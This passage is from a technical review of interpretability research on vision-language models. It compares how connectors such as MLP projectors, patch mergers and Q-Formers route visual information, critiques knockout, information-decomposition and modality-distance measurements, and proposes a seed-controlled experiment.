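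The third cut, which stops the last position from reading the question, also separates LLaVA-1.5 from the others. It barely affects Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, although it should hurt their performance if relations are text-mediated. The experimenters did not count the markers that structure a chat prompt as part of the "question" group and never blocked them, so visual information may pass from the question to the last position through these markers. Alternatively, the models might fall back on the direct route. The experimenters do not decide between these explanations.

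Low starting scores make some of the other results uninformative. LLaVA-1.5 answered 28.5% of the relations questions about shapes correctly, compared with 24.8% without the image. Knockout lowered its score by 3.7 points, the full amount that the image had added.

### Measuring information instead of cutting it

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much each group of tokens reveals about the answer. At every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, they averaged the visual tokens into one vector $X_V$ and the question tokens into another, $X_L$. They then split the information that the two vectors hold about the answer $Y$ into four parts:

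$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is the information that both vectors contain. $U_V$ is the information found only in the visual vector, and $U_L$ is the information found only in the question vector. $S$, the synergy, is the information available only from the two together. For example, if the picture contains a red door and a blue car and the question asks for the colour of the door, neither input alone determines the answer, so the information is synergy.

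On the six GQA question types that Zhang and colleagues used, $U_L$, the language part, made up about 82% of the total at the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 and 81% in LLaVA-1.6. The visual part was largest in the first layers and then shrank, while the language part rose steeply from about layer 19. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models translate visual evidence into language and then decide within language. They put the final synergy below 2%, but their table gives 2.5% to 11%, depending on the question type.

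The conclusion is consistent with the text-mediated route, but several details suggest that the 82% measures something else. $U_L$ includes information from the question's wording, which contains the possible answers in half of the question types. Synergy also stayed below 15% in every layer, including the earliest. Question tokens have had little chance to take up visual information there, so most of the answer should depend on combining the question with the image.

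Wu and colleagues' knockout test raises the most serious doubt. They cut every connection from image to question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. If $U_L$ consisted largely of visual evidence that had moved into the question tokens, it should have collapsed, but it changed by between −3.3% and +9.5%. They explain the increases as compensation, but with the connections cut, the question tokens have almost no source of visual information that could make up for the loss.

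The absolute values are also doubtful. Totals range from 14 to 32 bits, but a choice among a thousand equally likely answers contains only about 10. That limit applies if $Y$ is a discrete answer, as in the main text, but not if it is the model's score for the correct answer, as in the appendix. Wu and colleagues advise caution with the absolute numbers because their method averages, compresses and reshapes the vectors before the measurement. Even a perfect measurement would show only what the two groups of tokens contain, not which group the last position reads.

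### Video

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) extended knockout to video, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Each model received 16 frames of a video and two Italian sentences, labelled A and B, that differed in one detail. For example, one sentence might say that a girl was upset because of a cockroach, and the other because of a loud noise. The experiment covered 4,800 such pairs, divided equally among spatial, causal and temporal contrasts.

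Testa and colleagues put each sentence where the model's response would go, summed the log-probabilities of its words, and took the more probable sentence as the model's choice. They then cut the video off from one part of the prompt in all layers.

| Part that could not attend to the video | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| The instruction to choose a description | 5% to 9% |
| Sentence A | 15% to 25% |
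| Sentence B | 11% to 18% |
| The whole user text | 19% to 26% |
| The response | 3% to 8% |

Cutting off the response's access to the video had little effect, while doing the same to the two candidate sentences had a larger effect. Visual information evidently enters the text at descriptions that can be checked against the video. The instruction mentions nothing in the video, so little visual information is relevant to it. In a token-by-token analysis, nouns were among the words most affected, which makes sense if the model first has to find the girl and the cockroach.

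The task favours this route because the scored response repeats one of the option sentences in the prompt. The model can therefore select an option while processing the options and then copy it. The knockouts don't show whether the response normally also uses information directly from the video.

The temporal results provide little evidence about routes. With whole-sentence scoring, the models chose correctly in only 43% and 44% of temporal pairs, which is worse than guessing. On pairs containing "while", they scored 13% and 17%, even with full access to the video. When they only had to answer with the letter A or B, they got 77% and 73% of the temporal pairs right. Much of the failure therefore comes from the probabilities they assign to certain phrases.

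### Which connectors the evidence covers

| Study | Model | Connector | Visual tokens | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B | MLP projector | 576 | Knockout, nine layers at a time | Text-mediated |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | MLP projector | varies with the image | Same | Same |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | patch merger | about 1,600 on average | Knockout, descriptions | Gist through the text, details directly |
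| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLP projector | 576 | Same | Same |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B | MLP projector | 576; up to 2,304 | Information decomposition | Language part dominates |
| *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen3-VL-4B, 8B and 32B | patch merger | varies with the image | Patching; knockout on 4B | Depends on the task |
| *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* | InternVL3.5-4B | patch merger | 256 per tile | Patching, knockout | Depends on the task |
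| *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLP projector | 576 | Patching, knockout | Depends on the task, more text mediation |
| Testa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | patch merger | 16 frames | Knockout | Through the answer options |
| Testa and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MLP projector | 16 frames | Knockout | Through the answer options |

Every model in these five studies uses an MLP projector or a patch merger. None uses a connector with learned queries, such as a perceiver resampler or a Q-Former, so applying the results to those connectors would require further tests. Wu and colleagues expect that models like Flamingo, which take in the image through separate cross-attention layers, could behave quite differently.

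### Adapting the methods to compressed tokens

Knocking out the same number of visual tokens in Idefics2 and LLaVA-1.5 would not be a fair comparison, because Idefics2 has 64 and LLaVA-1.5 has 576. One token is 1.6% of the visual input in Idefics2 and 0.17% in LLaVA-1.5. Blocking nine tokens in LLaVA-1.5 for each one in Idefics2 equalizes the percentages but, as with pruning, does not equalize the image content that is blocked.

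A more informative test blocks increasing shares of the tokens at random and divides each loss by the loss from blocking all of them. For example, blocking all the tokens might lower both models' scores by 40 points, while blocking a random quarter lowers the first model's score by 2 points and the second's by 10. The fractions are then 0.05 and 0.25, and the second model's information is less widely duplicated.

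Even blocking all the visual tokens disturbs the two models to different degrees, because the softmax rescales the remaining attention weights. If attention were even and the prompt had 64 text tokens, blocking 576 visual tokens would multiply every other weight by ten, while blocking 64 would only double them. Some of the damage would then come from the rescaling rather than the loss of the image. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the attention weights unchanged and replacing each visual token's value vector with an average over many images.

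Cutting off an object is harder because it requires tokens that correspond to places. An object that covers 6 × 6 patches has 36 tokens of its own with an MLP projector. A 2 × 2 patch merger reduces these to 9 if the object lines up with the blocks. If the object is off by one patch in each direction, it touches 16 tokens, which also contain 28 patches of background, so the experiment is less precise but still works.

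With learned queries there is no such list of tokens. The connector's own attention weights $A_{ji}$, from query $j$ to patch $i$, allow a rough substitute, the share of each query's attention that falls on the object $O$:

$$s_j = \sum_{i \in O} A_{ji}$$

Suppose three queries account for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the attention a dog in the image receives. Blocking the first query's token removes 60% of that attention, but also 20% of the attention everything else received, and leaves the remaining 40% for the dog in the other two tokens. A weak effect could mean that the language model doesn't need information about the dog or that it gets that information elsewhere. In a connector with several layers, these shares are only a rough guide, like the Q-Former's attention maps.

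Causal patching avoids the problem if the experimenter changes the picture instead of selecting tokens. Two images that differ only in the dog produce two complete sets of visual tokens, whatever the connector. Swapping one set for the other, layer by layer, shows when the information has left the visual positions. The experimenter doesn't need to know which token contains the dog. A resampler makes the swap easier because it produces the same number of tokens for every image, whereas Qwen's models need two images of the same size. The method can't show which part of the image the model reads, but researchers can use it to compare the two routes across connectors.

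These knockouts need further changes for two designs. In InstructBLIP, they can't detect the selection the connector has already made. In Flamingo, the image has no positions in the text sequence, so the mask has to go into the added cross-attention layers. Both routes still exist there, since either the last word or the earlier words can attend to the image.

### What recurs and what varies

In nearly every model tested, the text before the answer takes up visual information. For short answers, it usually holds enough that the last position doesn't need direct access to the image. Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 all depend on this transfer for questions about how two objects relate. Most of the transfer happens before the later layers, in layers 20 to 40 of 80 in InternVL2-76B and layers 4 to 20 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of these models use MLP projectors and others use patch mergers,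 so none of this requires one token per patch.

The route for simple recognition varies between models, as does the effect of hiding the question from the last position. LLaVA-1.5 also uses text mediation to locate a single shape, whereas the two newer models read the image directly. The connector is only one of several differences that could explain this. LLaVA-1.5 has an MLP projector and the other two have patch mergers, but LLaVA-1.5 also has an older encoder, an older language model and far less training data, and Qwen3-VL adds image features after its first three layers. LLaVA-1.5 is also worse at the tasks, and a model that barely recognises positions may not have a consistent route for them.

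Models with the same type of connector also differ by large amounts. On the task about relations between shapes, cutting the image off from the question lowers the score of Qwen3-VL-4B by 10.5 points and that of InternVL3.5-4B by 37. Within the Qwen3-VL family, answers on this task follow the question tokens in 98% of cases at 4 billion parameters, 79.5% at 8 billion and 100% at 32 billion. A difference between two released models would have to be larger than these to be evidence about their connectors, and even then only matched training runs could rule out the encoder, the language model and the training data as the cause.

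## What changes inside when only the connector is changed

Two studies from 2024 trained LLaVA-1.5 with different connectors. Besides comparing scores, one traced generated words back to image patches, and the other measured how far visual vectors lie from text vectors.

### Tracing words back to patches

*DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the CLIP encoder, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model and the training data of LLaVA-1.5, and changed the connector. Its internal analysis covers models with three different connectors: the usual two-layer MLP, which the paper calls a linear projector; a Q-Former; and average pooling followed by a two-layer MLP. In this analysis, the Q-Former and the pooling connector each reduced 576 patches to 64 visual tokens.

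Their method adapts an existing technique for explaining transformers:

1. Give the model an image with its correct caption, and take the caption's words one at a time.
2. In each layer, multiply every attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the current word's score changes with that weight.
3. Set negative products to zero and average over the attention heads. Call the result $\bar{A}$.
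4. Start with $R$ as the identity matrix and update it at each layer with $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$.

The gradient makes the relevance map more informative than a plain attention map. An attention sink with a short value vector should have a small gradient and therefore get little relevance. In one picture, raw attention highlighted an irrelevant patch of sky that the relevance map did not.

Running the procedure through the language model gives a text-to-query map with one number for each of the $M$ visual tokens. Running it through the connector gives a query-to-patch map of $M \times N$ numbers. The text-to-patch map is their product:

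$$R_{\text{text} \to \text{patch}} = R_{\text{text} \to \text{query}} \times R_{\text{query} \to \text{patch}}$$

Suppose there are two queries and three patches, relevance is scaled to sum to one, and the current word depends 90% on query 1 and 10% on query 2.

| | Button | Rest of the remote control | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 to patch | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Query 2 to patch | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
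| Text to patch | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The button gets 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.10. Both queries give it 0.10, so any split of the word's relevance between them would produce the same value. In this calculation, the language model can't recover a patch that got little weight from the queries.

### Repeated queries and missing buttons

Yao and colleagues' main example is a photograph of several remote controls, with a caption about the one with purple and red buttons. With the MLP projector, the text-to-patch map highlighted the right remote. With the Q-Former, many of the 64 queries had similar maps, including two that highlighted the lower right panel of the same remote. None clearly covered the coloured buttons, and the text-to-patch map highlighted the wrong areas. With pooling, the text-to-patch map looked almost the same as with the MLP.

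The Q-Former also missed a boy's red and white tennis shoes in a second picture. In a third picture, which showed a small orange pick-up truck in traffic, all three connectors led to the right patches.

Yao and colleagues call the problem "double abstraction". The Q-Former first reduces the patches to a limited set of concepts, such as objects and textures, and the language model then extracts the information relevant to the text from those concepts. They argue that details lost in the first step are unavailable in the second, and that the connector needs a lot of training to summarize well. For example, they cite Qwen-VL, whose resampler model used 1.4 billion examples for pretraining and 50 million for fine-tuning. They propose instead to reduce the number of tokens by averaging neighbouring patches and to leave all the abstraction to the language model.

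This evidence consists of a handful of pictures. A stronger test would measure how similar the query maps are over thousands of images and use a probe to check whether the 64 outputs contain the buttons' colour.

The method also partly produces the contrast with the other two connectors. Only the Q-Former has attention weights from which to calculate a query-to-patch map. For the MLP, Yao and colleagues set the map to the identity, and for pooling they divided each token's relevance equally among the patches in its window. With 64 tokens, each window has nine patches. Yao and colleagues conclude that the pooled token covering the buttons retains their colours, but the map shows only that the buttons lie in its window, and an average of nine features may or may not preserve colour.

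The relevance maps do not measure routing either. After two layers, the update rule gives

$$R = I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$$

If a question token attends to the image in layer 1 and the last position attends to that question token in layer 2, the effect appears in $\bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$. If the last position attends to the image directly, the effect appears in $\bar{A}_1$ or $\bar{A}_2$. The map adds the direct and text-mediated routes together, so two connectors could have identical maps even if the information takes different routes.

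### What the scores say about double abstraction

For the benchmark comparison, Yao and colleagues used 144 visual tokens instead of 64 for every compressing connector, and added Honeybee's C-Abstractor and D-Abstractor. They trained the language model with LoRA. The column for locating objects shows the average of the three RefCOCO tests.

| Connector | Visual tokens | SEED-Bench images | POPE | Locating objects | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
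|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP projector | 576 | 65.1 | 86.8 | 44.9 | 74.9 | 58.4 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 62.8 | 85.9 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 56.2 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 60.5 | 84.5 | 37.8 | 70.9 | 55.9 |
| D-Abstractor | 144 | 60.0 | 84.6 | 31.0 | 71.1 | 55.1 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 55.3 | 79.0 | 12.4 | 65.6 | 50.7 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 0.9% on general benchmarks, 7.1% on locating objects and 2.9% on open-ended questions. These figures match pooling's average relative gains over the C-Abstractor. Pooling outscored the Q-Former by much more, with a lead of 28 points on locating objects, though the Q-Former scored 1.5 points higher on VizWiz.

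The main reported gains are weak support for the double abstraction argument, because the C-Abstractor has no learned queries and keeps the image grid. It may trail pooling simply because it has more to learn. Yao and colleagues also compared the two in six other combinations of encoder, language model and resolution, training only on instructions and skipping the captioning stage. Pooling then led on VQAv2 by 4.5 to 23.0 points, compared with 3.1 in the full recipe. The models differ in other ways too, but a connector made of untrained convolutional blocks should be hurt most by losing its first training stage.

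The Q-Former may have the same problem to a greater degree. Yao and colleagues initialized theirs from BLIP-2's weights, but BLIP-2's Q-Former has 12 layers and 32 queries, while theirs has two layers and 64 or 144 queries. It therefore lacked most of the pretrained layers, and at least half of its queries must have been initialized another way. Its only further training before instruction training was LLaVA-1.5's short captioning stage.

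Short training probably doesn't explain all of the repetition, because Xu and colleagues saw similar overlap in BLIP-2's fully pretrained Q-Former. The design may encourage overlap, and short training may make it worse. Longer training would help to separate these causes. Colour probes on the Q-Former's outputs should improve as training continues if the cause is insufficient training, but stay poor if the design makes double abstraction unavoidable. Yao and colleagues limit their claim to modest training budgets and accept MM1's finding that the connector matters little when resources are abundant.

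### The distance between visual and text vectors

*Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for judging the first training stage without completing the second. The Modality Integration Rate (MIR) compares the visual and text vectors at every layer of the language model. A low value means that the two sets are similarly distributed.

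They put 100 images and 100 news texts through the model and collected all the visual vectors at layer $k$ in one pool and all the text vectors in another. They divided both by the average length of the text vectors, so that layers with longer vectors do not dominate automatically, and removed vectors of extreme length. The rest of the calculation uses only the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each pool:

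$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_k \Big[\lVert \mu_{v,k} - \mu_{t,k}\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{v,k} + \Sigma_{t,k} - 2(\Sigma_{v,k}\Sigma_{t,k})^{1/2}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages, and the second measures how differently the vectors spread around those averages. When each vector is a single number, the expression in brackets reduces to $(\mu_v - \mu_t)^2 + (\sigma_v - \sigma_t)^2$. If the text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the image has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

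The connector comparison uses LLaVA-1.5's data and encoder. Scores are averages over nine benchmarks after the second training stage.

| Connector | MIR | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear layer | 3.454 | 63.6 |
| Two-layer MLP | 3.182 | 63.9 |
| Four-layer MLP | 3.446 | 63.7 |
| Q-Former | 3.673 | 53.7 |

The Q-Former has the highest MIR and by far the lowest score. Its MIR is 0.49 higher than the two-layer MLP's, which, with a natural logarithm, means that its summed distance is about 1.6 times as large.

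However, the Q-Former started from BERT, a text-only model, and Huang and colleagues left out BLIP-2's separate pretraining so that every connector would have the same two stages. This put the Q-Former at a disadvantage because it had no earlier training on images. They also don't report how many queries it used, so the comparison may mix the effect of connector type with that of a large difference in token count.

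The learning rate also affects MIR. All four connectors were trained at a rate of 0.001 in the first stage. When Huang and colleagues varied the rate for the two-layer MLP alone, MIR ranged from 2.808 at 0.0003 to 3.575 at 0.003. This 0.77 difference is larger than the gap between the MLP and the Q-Former, though the average score on seven benchmarks changed by only 1.3 points. A deep transformer may well need a different rate from a small MLP, but Huang and colleagues report only one rate for the Q-Former.

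MIR also differed between nominally identical models. The two-layer MLP with LLaVA-1.5's standard recipe has an MIR of 3.182 in the connector comparison and 3.374 elsewhere in the paper. The choice of test images can't explain this difference, since the average stayed between 3.374 and 3.379 with 20 or more samples. The two values may come from separate training runs, in which case retraining alone shifted MIR by 0.19, two fifths of the gap between the MLP and the Q-Former.

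### What a low distance means

The four connectors rank in the same order by MIR as by score, but a larger gap in MIR doesn't always mean a larger gap in score. Replacing the two-layer MLP with a linear layer raised MIR by 0.27 and lowered the score by 0.3 points. Replacing the linear layer with the Q-Former raised MIR by a further 0.22 and lowered the score by 9.9 points.

One reason is that the measure doesn't depend on which vector belongs to which image. Swapping visual vectors between a picture of a dog and a picture of a bus would leave the distance at that layer unchanged, because the vectors from all the images are pooled. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that MIR hardly changed when they paired the images with unrelated text. They present this as an advantage, since any sample can be used. But a connector could also get a low value by producing text-like vectors that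 contain no useful information about the picture.

The length of the visual tokens also strongly affects MIR. If the average text vector has length 1 and the average visual vector has length 10, the squared distance between them is at least 81. With lengths of 1 and 2, it can be as low as 1. Huang and colleagues note that the first layers, where visual tokens are much longer than text vectors, largely determine MIR. But in Fan and colleagues' test, shrinking LLaVA's visual tokens made image understanding worse, even though it should bring them closer to text by this measure.

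Huang and colleagues also intervened on the distance directly. After every layer of the language model, they multiplied each visual vector by a trained vector and added another:

$$\psi(f) = u \odot f + b$$

With this addition, LLaVA-1.5's MIR fell from 3.374 to 3.162 and its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.6. Almost half of the gain came from one of nine benchmarks, MMStar. This suggests that adjusting visual vectors inside the language model can help, but the extra parameters may help for reasons other than the smaller distance.

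### Two other sets of matched models

Krojer and colleagues also changed only the connector, replacing an MLP with a single matrix. Both designs keep one token per patch, so the test does not cover connectors that compress the tokens or use learned queries.

Their other comparisons show how much internal measurements can vary when the connector design stays fixed. With the same type of MLP, captions and number of training steps, 34% to 62% of visual tokens were interpretable with the input word table at the language model's input in their purpose-built models based on OLMo. In those based on Qwen2, the share was below 20% at every layer. The choice of encoder affected caption quality more than readability. Captions from models with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the CLIP and SigLIP models, though the DINOv2 models' visual tokens were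 about as readable with LatentLens. A result from comparing connectors with one pair of encoder and language model may therefore not hold for another pair.

The LLaVA-UHD v4 experiments come closest to what is needed to study routing. Fang and colleagues trained a resampler and a patch merger in five matched settings, with far more data than Yao or Huang and colleagues used, but compared only benchmark scores. They promise to release all model weights, and if the release includes these ten models, researchers could run knockouts on them without new training.

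Their other tests show why one run per design is not enough. Inside the image encoder, they merged each 2 × 2 block of patches by cross-attention, using either the top left patch or the block's average as the query. The top left patch scored 0.7 points higher after 8 million examples, but the average scored 0.5 points higher after 16 million. In another pair of tests, a patch merger inside the encoder scored 0.2 points above average pooling on the team's own data but 2.0 points below it on public data.

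None of these four studies separates the direct route from the text-mediated one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A suitable experiment would hold the encoder, language model and training data fixed and vary both the type of connector and the number of visual tokens. With a 24 × 24 grid of patches, the designs could be:

| Visual tokens | Patch merger | Average pooling | Free learned queries | Anchored queries |
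|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | Becomes an MLP projector | Becomes the same MLP projector | 576 queries | 576 queries |
| 144 | 2 × 2 blocks | 2 × 2 blocks | 144 queries | 144 queries |
| 64 | 3 × 3 blocks | 3 × 3 blocks | 64 queries | 64 queries |

Comparing models within a row isolates the effect of connector type, and comparing them within a column isolates the effect of token count. The first row includes a connector with 576 free queries. Builders have little practical reason to use one, but it would show what happens when visual tokens lose their fixed positions without becoming fewer. Anchored queries, like those in MS-Resampler, help separate the effect of attention from the effect of position.

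Training each of the table's eleven models with five random seeds takes 55 runs. The slowest model in Lin and colleagues' comparison, with 1,024 visual tokens, took 23 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, 55 runs on LLaVA-1.5's data would occupy one such machine for about 53 days, though most of these models would train faster. Most of the computing time would go to repeating some of the runs with ten or more times as much data, which is necessary to find out whether differences disappear once the queries have had enough training. Each connector should also get its own learning rate, chosen on separate questions.

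The main measurements would need some adjustment for the number of tokens:

| Outcome | Measurement | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout curve | Loss of accuracy when the question tokens or the last position cannot use the image, in one window of layers after another | Replace the visual tokens' value vectors with averages, so that the other attention weights stay the same |
| Pruning curve | Accuracy after random deletion of 10% to 90% of the visual tokens | Compare types only at the same starting number |
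| Sink count | Number of visual tokens whose keys resemble the text sink's and whose value vectors are short | Report the share of tokens as well as the number |

Causal patching should accompany the knockouts to show which route each model normally uses. All tests should use questions that every model answers correctly with the image and that a model without the image usually gets wrong. Otherwise a model with a weaker connector could seem to use a different route merely because it fails more often.

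### Judging connectors against seeds

A random seed sets the connector's initial weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce slightly different models. A difference between two connectors can be attributed to their design only if it is large compared with that variation.

The following numbers, which are invented, show how many points of accuracy each model loses when its question tokens can't use the image. Both connectors produce 144 visual tokens.

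| Seed | Patch merger | Free learned queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 29 |
| 2 | 27 | 33 |
| 3 | 25 | 31 |
| 4 | 29 | 35 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 |
| Mean | 26 | 32 |
| Variance between seeds | 4 | 5 |

The means differ by 6 points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{5} + \frac{5}{5}} \approx 1.34$$

For two groups of five, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.31 standard errors to each side, so the interval is 6 ± 3.1, or 2.9 to 9.1 points. In this example, the model with free queries relies more on the text-mediated route, and chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the difference.

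With only one run per connector, the conclusion could have depended heavily on the choice of seeds. The merger with seed 4 and the query model with seed 1 both lose 29 points, so the two connectors would have seemed identical. With seed 1 for the merger and seed 4 for the query model, their losses would have differed by 11 points.

If the standard deviation between seeds were 6 points instead of about 2, the same means would give an interval from −2.8 to 14.8, and we could not tell which connector relies more on the text. Narrowing the interval would require more seeds. Testing each model on more questions would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from the training runs.

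Using the same data order for both connectors at each seed can make the comparison more precise. In the table, the differences within each row are 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 points. Treating the runs as pairs gives a narrow interval of 5.1 to 6.9 points, because a seed that raises one connector's loss also raises the other's. In real runs, the two losses may be less closely correlated.

The same method can test whether the effect of connector type depends on token count. Suppose the two connectors differ by only 1 point at 64 tokens, with the same variation between seeds. The effect of type is then 5 points smaller at 64 tokens than at 144, with an interval of about 1 to 9 points. That would be evidence that type and token count interact, though the size of the interaction would remain uncertain.

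The experimenters should choose one or two main comparisons before training. Three outcomes measured over many layers, tasks and pairs of connectors could easily produce a hundred comparisons, and about five of those would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if the connector made no difference.
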